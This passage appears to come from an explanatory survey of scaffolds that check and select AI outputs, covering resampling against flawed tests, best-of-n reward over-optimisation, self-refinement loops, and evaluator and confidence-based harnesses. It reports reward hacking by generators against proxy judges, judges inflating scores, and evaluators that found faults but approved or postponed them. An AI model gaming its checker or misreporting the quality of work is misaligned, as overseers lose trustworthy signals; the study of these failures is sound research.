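Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured this ceiling on HumanEval and MBPP, the collections of programming problems that Reflexion used. The original tests were the checker, and a program counted as correct only if it also passed the extended version of each collection's tests, which has many more. The researchers used at least 200 programs per problem from each model on HumanEval and 50 on MBPP.

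The false passes included a function that should have returned the positive numbers in a list but also rounded them down to integers. The original tests contained only integers, so they didn't reveal the fault. Another program failed on an empty list, as the averaging function at the start did.

Programs from weaker models were more likely to be wrong even after passing the original tests. For several models, the share of passing programs that were correct was lower than GPT-4o's accuracy on a single attempt. Those models could not match GPT-4o by retrying against these tests, however many attempts they had. Stroebl and colleagues speculate that weaker models understand the problems less well. But the formula predicts the same pattern for any checker that accepts wrong answers at the same rate for every model, because a lower $p$ means that a larger share of the accepted answers is wrong.

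The number of attempts does matter when problems vary in difficulty. Suppose a scaffold uses the same checker as before, and the generator solves half of the problems 20% of the time and the other half 1% of the time. Among answers accepted on the first attempt, 68% are right, because most of them come from the easier problems. If the scaffold retries until it has an accepted answer for every problem, the share falls to 49%. The later acceptances come mostly from the hard problems, where an accepted answer is more likely to be wrong than right.

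A scaffold can therefore make too many attempts, even if compute is unlimited. If a wrong answer does as much harm as a right one does good, the scaffold in this example should stop after seven rejections. By then the problem is probably one of the hard ones, and an eighth attempt has a negative expected value.

Stroebl and colleagues found the same thing in their HumanEval experiments when they penalized each false pass. With a penalty four times the benefit of a correct program, the best limit was five attempts or fewer for all four Llama 3.1 and Code Llama models they show. Their fitted figures for Llama 3.1 8B show why. It solved easy problems 87% of the time and hard ones 13%, and the tests passed a quarter of its wrong programs. The formula then gives 96% correct among accepted programs on easy problems and 37% on hard ones. In a theoretical version of the experiment with a penalty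 ten times the benefit, nearly every model did best by not attempting the problems.

The exact limits depend on these models and tests. The rate of false passes rose steeply with more attempts for Llama 3.1 70B but gradually for the Code Llama models, and Stroebl and colleagues couldn't explain the difference. They used tests written by people and set up the comparison so that the checker never rejected correct code. Tests that a model writes for itself, as in Reflexion, can also reject a lot of correct code.

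### When the score rises and quality falls

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer instead of applying a threshold, but a larger $n$ makes it more likely that some bad answer gets a misleadingly high score. Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, compare this to the *winner's curse* in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be someone who has overestimated the item's value.

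Overestimation alone doesn't necessarily make the chosen answers worse. Suppose a score is the sum of true quality and random error, both normally distributed with the same variance. On average, half of an answer's lead in score then reflects higher quality. Increasing $n$ still improves quality, but by less than it raises the score. For quality to fall, the errors have to be worse among unusual answers. For instance, if longer answers were usually better in a reward model's training data, the model might keep adding points for length long after the extra words had stopped helping.

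Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Asking people to judge thousands of answers would have been too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion weights instead. They had this "gold" model compare 100,000 pairs of answers, and used the results to train and test smaller "proxy" reward models with 3 million to 3 billion weights. The scaffold picked answers by their proxy scores, and the researchers then checked the gold scores of those answers.

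They measured the strength of the selection by how far it shifts the distribution of answers. Let $u$ be the fraction of the generator's possible answers that score below a given answer. For a single random answer, $u$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. For the best of $n$, it has density $nu^{n-1}$, which piles up near 1. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another, is then

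$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 nu^{n-1} \log\left(nu^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}.$$

With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$ and the generator's average gold score set to zero, this curve fitted the gold scores well:

$$R(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d).$$

Here $\alpha$ describes how quickly selection improves the gold score at first, and $\beta$ how quickly the reward model's errors offset that improvement. The gold score peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, then falls while the proxy score continues to rise, which is called *over-optimisation* or *reward hacking*.

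To see what the curve implies, take $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ (illustrative values, not measured ones):

| Answers sampled ($n$) | KL | $d$ | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.83 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The first ten samples bring most of the benefit. Quality declines slowly after the peak because KL grows only with the logarithm of $n$, and losing the whole gain would take about 24 million samples. With these values, stopping at ten samples would give up some quality but save a lot of computing and stay well short of the peak. With a less reliable proxy, the peak would come at fewer samples.

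Gao and colleagues chose the formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and it then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$. Larger proxies and more training data led to higher gold scores. Proxies of every size were barely better than chance when trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons. A larger generator gained less from selection, but its gold score peaked at nearly the same KL. Reinforcement learning against the proxies also made the gold score rise and then fall, but along a different curve and at larger KL values.

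The weakness is that the gold standard is also a reward model. Gao and colleagues give an example in which the question is "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With $n = 10$, the scaffold chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With $n = 100$, it chose a description of a tornado, which had a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. But with $n = 30{,}000$, it chose an answer about potholes, which had a gold score of 0.55, higher than the sponge's. Scores on individual questions are noisier than the averages, but the example shows that a high gold score doesn't guarantee a good answer.

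### How much the reward model matters

A revised law accounts for how much preference data the proxy learned from. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, tested it with a gold model of 70 billion weights and proxies based on models of 0.6 to 4 billion. The law explained 97% to 99% of the variation, but the gold standard was again a model.

Mathematics problems avoid this weakness because they have known answers. In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) used each of four reward models to choose among 8,192 answers by Phi-3-Mini to each GSM8K problem. With the smallest reward model, which has 1.4 billion weights, accuracy was 5.6% lower than without any selection. With the other three it was higher, by 4.1% at 2 billion weights, 12.1% at 3 billion and 13.1% at 7 billion. The reward models differed in more than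 size, so size may not explain the results, but they show that choosing among thousands of answers doesn't always lower accuracy.

The loss can be severe when the reward model suits the task poorly. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) mainly used the 1.4-billion-weight reward model, this time with answers from Llama-3.2-3B. On GSM8K, accuracy peaked at 79.3% and fell to 71.5% at $n = 512$. On BigBench-Hard, a set of hard reasoning tasks, it fell from 17.3% to 1.7%.

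Their remedy lowers the scores of unusual answers. A small network learns to predict the reward model's internal activity on ordinary answers to GSM8K training problems. It predicts badly when an answer is unlike the ones it has learned from, so the scaffold subtracts a multiple of the prediction error from the reward:

$$\text{adjusted score} = \hat r(x, y) - \lambda \times \text{prediction error}.$$

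With this adjustment, accuracy at $n = 512$ was 81.1% on GSM8K and 11.0% on BigBench-Hard. When Yu and colleagues instead ignored the reward and picked the answer with the smallest prediction error, accuracy fell slightly to 80.3% on GSM8K and doubled to 22.1% on BigBench-Hard. Much of the benefit seems to have come from preferring typical answers, which is perhaps similar to taking a vote.

Khalaf and colleagues instead look for the best $n$. They present a theorem that average true quality changes direction at most once as $n$ grows, so it can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. A scaffold could then locate the peak using a sample of answers with both reward-model scores and trusted scores. The paper's title, "Inevitability of Reward Hacking", overstates the result, since the theorem allows quality to rise throughout.

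The theorem is also too broad as stated, because it places almost no restriction on how true quality depends on the score. Suppose an answer that outscores a fraction $u$ of the others has quality $u - 1.8u^2 + 0.95u^3$, which rises, falls and rises again as $u$ increases. The average quality of the best of $n$ is then

$$\frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{1.8n}{n+2} + \frac{0.95n}{n+3}.$$

This increases up to $n = 2$, decreases until $n = 9$ and then increases again, so it changes direction twice. The conclusion does hold if quality changes direction at most once as the score rises. That may be common in practice, but a designer would have to check it.

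A scaffold can also use *soft best-of-n*, which picks each answer with probability proportional to $e^{\lambda \hat r}$, where $\hat r$ is the answer's score. Higher-scoring answers are more likely to be picked, but the top one isn't guaranteed. At $\lambda = 0$ every answer is equally likely, and as $\lambda$ grows the method approaches ordinary best-of-n. Khalaf and colleagues tested it with a reward model whose scores they made misleading for only the top 5% of answers. From about $n = 50$, soft best-of-n with a well-chosen $\lambda$ gave about 10% higher true quality than always taking the top score.

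The method has also had modest success with robots. *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) applies it to models that turn images and instructions into actions. With 75 candidates, soft selection raised the safe completion rate from 48.7% to 53.0% in one condition and cut violations from 7.8% to 5.2%. No single setting worked best for both measures under every kind of error tested.

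All these corrections limit the damage from a reward model's errors but don't remove the errors. Huang, Block and colleagues prove that if the reward model is inaccurate enough, no selection method can guarantee a good answer, even with unlimited samples.

### Essays that improve only for their judge

A refinement loop can also over-optimise, even though it writes drafts one after another and its critic gives written feedback as well as scores. *Spontaneous Reward Hacking in Iterative Self-Refinement* (Pan, He and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 23 personal essays that people had written for college applications. One model played both author and judge. In each of five rounds, the judge scored the essay from 1 to 10 for grammar, depth, detail and style, gave it an overall score, and suggested improvements. The author then rewrote it.

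The researchers also hired 23 people with a background in the humanities to score the essays on the same criteria. Three of them scored each version, and nobody saw two versions of the same essay. An "offline" judge, the same model with no access to the earlier rounds, also scored each version.

With GPT-3.5, the judge in the loop and the human readers gave the original essays similar scores. The judge's scores then climbed well above the readers' and levelled off, so they didn't show the decline that the readers saw in the last round. Grammar was the only area where both sets of scores kept rising.

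Context seems to have mattered here, as it did for the code ratings in *Self-Attribution Bias*. The offline judge was the same model as the author but did not have the conversation, and its scores stayed close to the readers'. Pan and colleagues suggest that author and judge fall for the same shortcuts because they are the same model, but that can't be the whole explanation.

Pan and colleagues tested the role of context by letting the author and the judge each see either one or three earlier rounds. When both saw the same number, the judge's scores diverged from the readers', and the gap was larger with three rounds than with one. When one saw three rounds and the other saw one, the gap was no longer statistically significant. The amount of context can't explain this difference, since the mismatched pairs saw more rounds in total than the pair that saw one each.

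It isn't clear why a mismatch should help. A judge that has access to its own earlier advice might score an essay higher for following it, whether or not the essay is better, but that would also apply to some of the mismatched pairs. With only 23 essays in each arrangement, a real gap could fail to reach significance. GPT-4 had a smaller gap, and readers' scores for its essays rose in the later rounds, so a stronger model may be less prone to the problem, though two models are too few to establish a trend.

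A scaffold that decides when to stop can use an offline judge as a precaution. The judge in the loop can keep giving advice, while a separate call with a fresh context scores each draft and determines which one to keep. This adds only one call per round. In the GPT-3.5 experiment, the separate scores would have tracked the readers' opinion better. But if the scaffold sampled enough drafts and always kept the top scorer, it would start to select for the offline judge's mistakes as well.

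## An evaluator that tests running software

Most of the critics described so far judged finished text, so they can miss faults that appear only when someone uses a program. Whether a web application works depends on how it is deployed, how a browser displays it and what users do with it. *From Runnable to Shippable* (2026) points out that terminal and compiler output alone captures none of this.

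In March 2026, Prithvi Rajasekaran of Anthropic described a system whose critic tests the program by using it in a browser. His article, *Harness Design for Long-Running Application Development*, is an engineer's account of his own experiments and contains few measurements. But he explains how the critic failed at first, how he corrected it, and what happened when he switched to a better model for building the program.

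### Three roles and an agreement on what "done" means

The system consists of a planner, a generator and an evaluator. Each is an agent, meaning a model that the scaffold calls repeatedly, with tools such as a file editor, until its part of the work is finished. All three ran on Claude. In the first version, a build went as follows:

1. The planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a product specification. Rajasekaran told it to be ambitious about features but to leave out technical details, because a wrong technical decision at this stage would affect everything built on it.
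2. The generator chose one feature and proposed what it would build and how to verify it. The evaluator reviewed the proposal, and the two revised it until they agreed. Rajasekaran calls the result a *sprint contract* (a sprint is a short stage of software development).
3. The generator wrote the code, checked its own work and handed it over.
4. The evaluator used Playwright, a tool for controlling a browser, to click through the running program as a user would. It also tested the server's responses and the state of the database.
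5. The evaluator scored the sprint on product depth, functionality, visual design and code quality. If any score fell below a fixed threshold, the sprint failed and the generator received detailed feedback.

The agents communicated through files. One agent wrote a file, and another replied in the same file or a new one, so a person could read the negotiations and complaints afterwards.

The contract set the standard before there was any code to defend. It also had to be specific enough to test. The contract for a level editor, for example, had 27 criteria. *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* (Prabaker and Wilson, 2026), a talk by two of Rajasekaran's colleagues, describes similar checks in an earlier Anthropic system. For a chat program, the check might be to send a message, reload the page and see whether the message is still there. A message box that appeared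 on the screen but didn't save the message would fail.

Because each criterion had its own threshold, an attractive design couldn't make up for a broken feature, as it could have if the scaffold had averaged the scores. But separate thresholds also give a good sprint more ways to fail. If each of the four scores had an independent 5% chance of wrongly falling below its threshold, a sprint that deserved to pass would fail with probability $1 - 0.95^4$, or about 19%.

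The evaluator had better evidence than a critic that only reads code, because it could observe in a browser what happened after a key press. Its verdict still depended on a model's judgment. The model chose which keys to press, decided whether the result was acceptable, and assigned the scores to which the thresholds applied.

### One game maker that worked and one that didn't

Rajasekaran compared the system with a single agent, using Claude Opus 4.5 for both. The task was to build a program for making retro video games, with editors for levels and sprites (the small images that represent characters and objects) and a mode for playing the games.

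The single agent's program looked plausible at first. It had the editors, although the layout wasted space. But when Rajasekaran started a game, his characters appeared on screen and didn't respond to input. The code that defined them wasn't properly connected to the code that ran the game, and nothing in the interface showed this.

In the full system, the planner turned the same request into 16 features spread over ten sprints, including animation, sound and an AI assistant for designing levels. Rajasekaran could move his character and play the game, but the character overlapped with a platform after landing on it, and a wall too high to jump blocked the way. The run took about six hours and cost about \$200, according to Prabaker and Wilson. Rajasekaran says it cost over 20 times as much as the single agent's run, which must therefore have cost less than \$10.

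These were single runs on one request, and the person who designed the system judged the results. Another pair of runs might have turned out differently. Prabaker presented the system as an expensive experiment rather than an efficient way to build applications.

Even if the difference is typical, it doesn't show how much the evaluator contributed, because the full system also had a planner, contracts and far more computing. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) warns about this kind of comparison, since replacing several agents with one while cutting the number of calls changes two things at once. A fairer test would include a single agent with the same specification and a budget of \$200.

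Including a single agent that has to play the game it built would also help. In the earlier Anthropic system, the coding agent tested each feature in a browser itself. Any agent, including the one that wrote the program, would have found the worst fault in the single agent's program by pressing an arrow key. So the program may have needed testing in use more than a separate judge.

*EdgeBench* (2026) provides some evidence that how a long run is organized matters even when the time is fixed, from a small experiment with GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 on 12-hour tasks. In one version, the agent set itself a goal and could mark it complete only after validating the work. In another, the scaffold repeatedly started a new session and passed on a judge's feedback in a file. Both often did better than one continuing session, but not for every task and model. The second version changed both the context and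 the feedback, so it has the same weakness as the game-maker comparison, on a smaller scale.

The evaluator's bug reports are more direct evidence that it was useful. One concerned the order of *routes*, the rules a server uses to decide which code handles a web address. If a general rule for `/levels/{id}` comes before a specific one for `/levels/new`, for example, the server may treat "new" as a level's ID. Prabaker recalled that the routing bug in the game maker had passed the unit tests but could have broken the program in production. Another report described a logic error affecting the delete key.

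### Making the evaluator harder to please

Rajasekaran built a separate evaluator because he had seen agents confidently praise their own mediocre work, an observation consistent with the controlled comparisons by Khullar and colleagues. Separation alone didn't solve the problem, because the evaluator was still a language model, and in his experience language models tend to rate text and code from other language models generously.

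Early evaluators found real faults, then reasoned that they weren't serious and approved the work. They also tested superficially and missed subtle bugs. Prabaker recalled that some early versions postponed bugs instead of requiring a fix. When an evaluator dismissed or postponed a fault, its monitoring had worked, since its notes recorded the fault, but the generator received the wrong decision. Counting only the faults a critic mentions would miss this failure.

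Rajasekaran read the evaluator's logs, looked for judgements that differed from his, and changed its prompt to correct them. After several rounds, he found its grading reasonable. It still missed small layout problems and bugs in deeply nested features that it hadn't tested thoroughly.

He found this far easier than making a generator critical of its own work. Prabaker said that criticism can be easier than construction, just as people can recognise flaws in a painting or a meal without being able to make a better one. That explains why a model might judge well, but not why it should judge better in a separate role. Perhaps a harsh prompt does less damage to an evaluator because it doesn't also have to finish the program. Neither account includes an experiment on this, such as tuning a generator and an evaluator with equal effort and comparing their verdicts on the same bugs.

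Tuning the evaluator against one person's judgement is also circular. Rajasekaran taught the evaluator his standards, the evaluator pushed the generator towards them, and he then judged the finished program. This matters little for faults anyone would recognise, such as a game that doesn't respond to the arrow keys, but it matters more for visual design, where his work began.

In the design experiments, a generator made a web page and an evaluator scored it for design quality, originality, craft and functionality. Rajasekaran gave more weight to design quality and originality because Claude already did well on the other two. He calibrated the evaluator with examples of detailed scores. The loop ran for 5 to 15 rounds and took up to four hours. After each round, the generator could refine its design or start over. When the task was a page for a Dutch art museum, the generator had produced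 a polished but conventional design by the ninth round. In the tenth, it replaced that design with a three-dimensional gallery that visitors explored by walking through doorways.

Some of the improvement didn't depend on the evaluator's feedback. Both agents had the criteria in their prompts, and even the first designs were noticeably better than those from a model without the criteria. Huang and colleagues found something similar when they moved a requirement from Self-Refine's feedback prompt into its first prompt. A phrase in the criteria about "museum quality" also had the side effect of making the designs more alike.

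Scores generally rose over the rounds, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred a design from the middle of a run to the last one. That could be ordinary variation in taste, or a mild case of the over-optimisation that Pan and colleagues found with essays. A scaffold can handle both cases by keeping every version and letting a person choose among them.

### When the evaluator stops being worth its cost

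Rajasekaran argues that every part of a scaffold encodes an assumption that the model can't do something by itself. That assumption may be wrong from the start or become wrong when a better model arrives.

His example is *context anxiety*, a tendency to wrap up work too early as the model approaches what it takes to be the limit of its context. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did this so strongly that an earlier scaffold had to keep starting new sessions, with a file to hand over the state of the work. Opus 4.5 largely stopped doing it, and Rajasekaran dropped the resets. (Prabaker dated the change to Opus 4.6 in his talk, so these observations are fairly informal.)

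Rajasekaran also tried to simplify the rest of the system. He first cut it back drastically, but couldn't match the original performance or tell which parts had mattered, so he began removing one part at a time. Anthropic released Opus 4.6 while he was doing this, which gave him another reason to simplify. The sprints were now unnecessary because Opus 4.6 could build coherently for over two hours without them. He kept the planner because without it the generator started building too soon and produced fewer features.

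The evaluator moved to the end of the build. With Opus 4.5, it had caught meaningful faults throughout the build, because the applications were close to the limit of what the generator could do alone. Opus 4.6 handled many of the same tasks reliably, so the evaluator became unnecessary overhead for those. It still helped with parts of a build that were at the edge of the model's ability.

A rough calculation shows why its value depends on the task. Let $p$ be the chance that a build contains a serious fault, $d$ the chance that the evaluator catches it and the generator fixes it, $V$ the value of the fix and $C$ the cost of the evaluation, including false alarms. The evaluation is worth running if

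$$p\,d\,V > C.$$

Suppose fixing a serious fault is worth \$200, the evaluator leads to a fix for half of these faults, and each evaluation costs \$10. If the probability $p$ that a build has a serious fault is 60%, an evaluation has an expected value of \$60 before its cost. If a better generator lowers $p$ to 5%, that value falls to \$5, so the evaluation is no longer worth running, even though the evaluator is as good as before. Harder tasks would raise $p$ again.

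Rajasekaran tested the simplified system by asking it to build a browser program for composing, recording and mixing music. The run took about 4 hours and cost \$124. That was less than for the game maker, but the tasks were different, so the figures don't measure what the simplification saved.

The evaluator still found large gaps. In the first round, it reported that users couldn't drag clips along the timeline and that the instruments had no control panels. In the second, it found that the recording button switched on and off without capturing any sound. The generator fixed faults like these between rounds, and Rajasekaran made a short piece of music by giving instructions to the program's built-in agent.

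The people who listened to the music said it was poor. Claude could operate the controls but couldn't hear the result, so testing the running program gave the evaluator no evidence about how the music sounded.

### Do newer models still need one?

Anthropic has since turned the idea into a product. *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) describes a feature called "outcomes", in which a developer writes down what success looks like and a separate grader checks the work in its own context. In Anthropic's tests, the feature raised the success rate by up to 10 points compared with an ordinary prompting loop, with the largest gains on the hardest problems. Rajasekaran's account would predict that pattern, but the evidence is weak. An earlier announcement, *Claude Managed Agents*, gives the same figure for the service as a whole, from internal tests on generating structured files, so it isn't clear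 how much of the gain came from the grader.

Anthropic's advice on verification differs between two of its newer models. *Prompting Claude Opus 5* says that the model checks its work without being told to. The guide advises developers to remove instructions to verify, including instructions to use a separate agent for it, and older scaffolding that adds verification steps. It claims that this saves tokens "with no loss in quality". But *Prompting Claude Fable 5* recommends separate verifiers with a fresh context for long runs, because they tend to do better than self-critique.

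The two recommendations may be compatible. A second check adds little if the model has just done the same check itself, and more if a run lasts for hours or days and errors have had time to accumulate. The Opus 5 guide also describes that model's teams of writers and verifiers as effective, so Anthropic can't mean that separate verification never works. But neither guide includes the measurements behind its advice. Anthropic's *Prompting best practices* tells developers to treat advice about a named model as measured on that model and to retest it before applying it to another.

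Other scaffolding has become unnecessary. Anthropic removed over 80% of the standing instructions in Claude Code, its coding tool, for models such as Opus 5 and Fable 5. *The new rules of context engineering for Claude 5 generation models* reports no measurable loss on the company's coding evaluations. Anthropic removed instructions to the model, not a separate judge, so the result supports Rajasekaran's general principle more than any conclusion about evaluators.

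It is also unclear how widely the full system applies. Wilson thinks it mainly suits new projects, unless developers do substantial work to adapt it. An existing product has its own conventions, which the evaluator would have to learn. Prabaker didn't name any internal tool that the system had built from start to finish, but said his colleagues had reused parts of it, such as having one agent fix a bug and another judge the fix.

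Better evidence comes from outside Anthropic. *VETR* (2026) tested a recent model, GPT-5.6-luna, on 280 tasks in the 3D graphics program Blender. A generator wrote code, and a verifier with a separate context inspected the visual result. The paper compared results on the same tasks with one part removed at a time. Removing the verifier raised the two measures used by 6.6% and 28.2% (lower is better), so this model still gained from having its work checked.

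When the generator and verifier shared one memory instead, the measures rose by 12.7% and 23.7%. On the first measure, a verifier with shared memory was associated with a larger loss than having no verifier, and on the second it recovered little of the benefit of having a verifier. Sharing memory also changed what the generator had to read, which could account for part of the loss.

Two checkers can also benefit from separate contexts. *VeriHarness* (2026) runs one investigation into claims on which candidate answers disagree and another into claims they all share. Combining them in one context lowered the score on all five benchmarks, although removing the system's skill library lowered scores more.

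Rajasekaran's colleagues had reached a similar conclusion by trial and error. They tried showing the evaluator a record of the generator's work, including its reasoning, and preferred a structured handover without it. According to Prabaker and Wilson, a critic that reads the builder's reasoning can also pick up the builder's mistaken confidence. The evaluator had to report that the delete key didn't work, and the generator, which had written the code, had to find out why.

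## A scaffold that acts on the model's own confidence

In Rajasekaran's system, a separate agent judged the work. Cao and colleagues instead had the model that solves a problem rate its own chances of being right, and had the scaffold, a program around the model, decide whether to retry. They built this *metacognitive harness* because they think models have useful confidence but don't act on it.

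### Do models act on their confidence?

Cao and colleagues asked nine models for two scores between 0 and 1 on each of 100 problems. The *advance score*, which a model gives before it starts solving, is for how strongly it feels that it knows the answer. The *answer score*, which it gives afterwards, is for how sure it is that its answer is correct. (The paper calls them "feeling of knowing" and "judgment of learning", after Nelson and Narens.)

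Models were generally right more often when their confidence scores were higher. But they didn't consistently reason for longer when their scores were low, and several open-weight models reasoned for longer when they were more confident. Anthropic's models often wrote less when they were confident, which looks like acting on confidence. The evidence that models don't consistently act on their confidence is therefore weaker for this family, which Cao and colleagues went on to use.

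Reasoning length is also an imperfect measure of control. One benchmark question is which present-day Vietnamese province was the site of the Ming general Mu Sheng's first major defeat. A model that hasn't learned this fact may gain little from reasoning longer.

Models seem to use confidence when they can decline to answer. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, gave GPT-4o 1,000 factual questions with four options each and recorded the probability it assigned to its choice. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, to abstain. GPT-4o abstained on 56.6% of them, and its earlier confidence was a far better predictor of abstention than the difficulty of the question.

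They also intervened on the internal activity of another model, Gemma 3 27B. Pushing the activity towards a high-confidence pattern lowered abstention to 7.0%, and pushing it the other way raised abstention to 66.5%. They derived the pattern by comparing cases where the model strongly preferred an answer over abstaining with cases where that preference was slight. The intervention may therefore have changed the preference for abstaining directly, as well as the confidence behind it.

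GPT-4o also used its confidence poorly. Its accuracy was 63.7% when it had to answer everything, and only 69.1% on the 434 questions it chose to answer. On similar questions, its confidence had an AUROC of 0.90. Suppose it had answered the 434 questions it was most confident about, and $x$ of those answers were wrong. Each of them would rank above the $203 + x$ right answers left out, and an AUROC of 0.90 allows only a tenth of all pairs to be in the wrong order:

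$$x(203 + x) \le 0.1 \times 637 \times 363.$$

So $x$ could be at most 81, and at least 81% of the answers would have been right. The prompt may explain part of the shortfall. It warned that some questions might have no correct option, which gave the model a reason to abstain other than low confidence.

*MIRROR* (Wang, 2026) tested whether 16 models would behave differently if given information about their own weaknesses. The main measure was how often a model went ahead alone in one of its weak subjects and got the answer wrong. This happened in 60.0% of cases at first, and in 60.5% when the prompt included the model's own test scores. Instructing the model to take the scores into account lowered the rate to 51.4%. When a program made the decision and passed work in weak subjects to someone else, the rate was 14.3%.

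The last figure is partly true by definition, because work that the model hands over can't count as its failure. With a helper that was right about half the time, the success rate rose from 37.3% to 47.5%. The model would have failed 61.3% of the tasks the program handed over, but it failed about that often overall, so these figures don't show that the program picked out failures better than chance. The program also relied on measured accuracy in each subject, not on the model's confidence. Giving models their scores changed almost nothing, which is the more informative result. Van Duijn and colleagues call this kind of mismatch a *knowing–doing gap*.

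### From a score to a retry

Cao and colleagues' scaffold works as follows:

1. The model reads the problem and gives its advance score with a short reason. The prompt forbids any calculation.
2. In a single call, the model solves the problem, then gives its answer score and the reason for it.
3. A small classifier uses the two scores to estimate the probability that the answer is right. If the estimate is high enough (0.7 in the version they analysed most closely), the scaffold stops.
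4. Otherwise, the scaffold starts another attempt, up to a total of four. The new prompt contains the earlier answers, their scores and the model's stated doubts, and asks for a different method. It leaves out the earlier reasoning, so that the model is less likely to repeat a mistake.
5. If there are several attempts, a separate call with a fresh context chooses one. It receives the answers and reasoning in random order, without any scores, and can't write a new answer.

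One problem was to find the total resistance between two points in a diagram of 20 identical resistors, each with resistance $R$. The model's advance score was 0.45. It misread the layout, answered $4R$ and gave that answer a score of 0.72, which was too low for the scaffold to stop. On the second attempt, the model counted again and reached the correct answer, $2R$, with a higher score.

The question about Mu Sheng took all four attempts, and each named a different province. A vote would have been tied, but the final call picked the correct province, Nam Dinh.

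The classifier learned its rule from 100 separate problems with known answers. The system receives no outside signal while it works on a new problem, but those known answers have already determined what a score of 0.72 means for this model.

The model gives its answer score in the same response as its answer. Khullar and colleagues found that models rated their own code most leniently with this placement. Asking for the score in a fresh context might make it more accurate but would require another call. Cao and colleagues didn't try this.

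### Which models give usable scores

Before building on a model's scores, Cao and colleagues required an AUROC of at least 0.60 and a *calibration error* (the average gap between confidence and accuracy) of at most 0.15. They applied both requirements to the advance score, the answer score and the classifier's combined estimate.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the only model to pass all six tests, so the main experiment used it. Its combined estimate had an AUROC of 0.757 and a calibration error of 0.087. Most of the others failed because their raw scores were badly calibrated. Gemini 3 Flash, for example, had calibration errors of about 0.5 for both scores.

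But the classifier is meant to correct such errors, and it brought the calibration error below 0.15 for most models. Five other models also had a higher combined AUROC than Sonnet. Their scores might have worked just as well in the scaffold, and Cao and colleagues agree that some other models could benefit.

The figures are uncertain. Cao and colleagues chose each model's classifier from 134 candidates by how well it did on the same 100 problems, which makes the winner look better than it is. Trinity, one of the five models, solved only 4% of the problems, so its AUROC depends on four right answers.

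### Gains and costs on 1,859 questions

The main experiment used expert-level academic questions (HLE-Verified), programming problems (LiveCodeBench) and problems that require reasoning about images (R-Bench-V). Every method used Sonnet 4.6 to solve them. The table gives accuracy across all questions, and the average number of attempts and average cost per question. The last column gives the share of questions where at least one attempt was right, which is the accuracy that perfect selection among the attempts would achieve.

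| Method | Accuracy (%) | Attempts | Cost | Some attempt right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single attempt | 48.3 | 1.0 | \$0.29 | – |
| Reward model picks from four attempts | 49.8 | 4.0 | \$1.32 | 60.5 |
| Longer reasoning, prompted by "Wait" | 51.5 | 1.0 | \$0.67 | 51.5 |
| Self-Refine | 52.4 | 1.5 | \$0.45 | 56.6 |
| A model combines four attempts | 53.7 | 4.0 | \$1.42 | 60.5 |
| Metacognitive harness | 56.9 | 2.4 | \$0.78 | 62.2 |

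The harness beat the next best method by 3.2 points at little more than half the cost. That lead is about twice its standard error even if we treat the two runs as independent, so it probably isn't luck. Most of the lead came from the image problems, where combining four attempts barely improved on a single one and the reward model's choices lowered accuracy.

Two results on the academic questions are puzzling. Self-Refine supposedly cost less than a single attempt (\$0.41 against \$0.50), although it averaged 1.7 attempts. The harness averaged 1.4 attempts, yet it found a right answer to 64.0% of the questions, against 63.0% for four independent attempts. If its first attempts were right as often as a single attempt (48.0%), then 0.4 extra attempts per question added 16 percentage points, so two in five extra attempts must have solved a problem that the model had just got wrong. Retries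 that take earlier doubts into account may be that much better, but the result needs repeating.

The gains depended strongly on the answer score after the first attempt. On low-confidence problems, accuracy rose from 0.16 to 0.42, and on medium-confidence ones from 0.36 to 0.55. On high-confidence problems it fell slightly, from 0.67 to 0.64.

Low-confidence problems had more to gain because the model got more of them wrong. The improvement from 0.16 to 0.42 equals 31% of the wrong answers, and the one from 0.36 to 0.55 equals 30%. So low confidence helped locate mistakes, but it didn't help predict which ones a retry would fix. The scaffold tends to accept high-confidence answers, so it can do little about the third of them that were also wrong.

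### Were the scores responsible for the gain?

Unlike the other methods, the harness decides when to stop, tells the model about its earlier doubts, hides the earlier reasoning, and requires the model to choose an existing answer in the final call. Any of these differences could have raised accuracy.

To separate them, Cao and colleagues changed one part at a time on 100 of the benchmark questions. A single attempt got 44.0% right, and the full system got 47.0% (95% confidence interval 37% to 57%). When the scaffold retried at random, with the same average number of attempts, it got 45.7%. The 1.3-point difference between random retries and the full system is too small to establish that the confidence scores caused the gain.

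A better stopping rule also could not have helped much. The model found a right answer to only 53% of the questions, even with four attempts at each. Any rule for retrying and selecting among those attempts could have added at most nine correct answers. Running the random version on all 1,859 questions would have been a much stronger test.

Other changes lowered accuracy more. Accuracy was 42.0% without the answer score, 45.0% without the advance score, and 42.0% with a hand-written formula in place of the classifier. Showing the model its full earlier reasoning gave 40.0%, which fits the idea that a model can get stuck on its first approach. But the confidence intervals for all these versions overlap with the full system's.

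The same experiment does show that the confidence scores were informative. When the full system stopped after one attempt, its answer was right 76.7% of the time, compared with 42.6% for the random version. Confidence helped the scaffold avoid retrying problems that the model had already solved. This saves money and, with a fixed budget, leaves more attempts for the other problems, but its effect on accuracy remains unproven.

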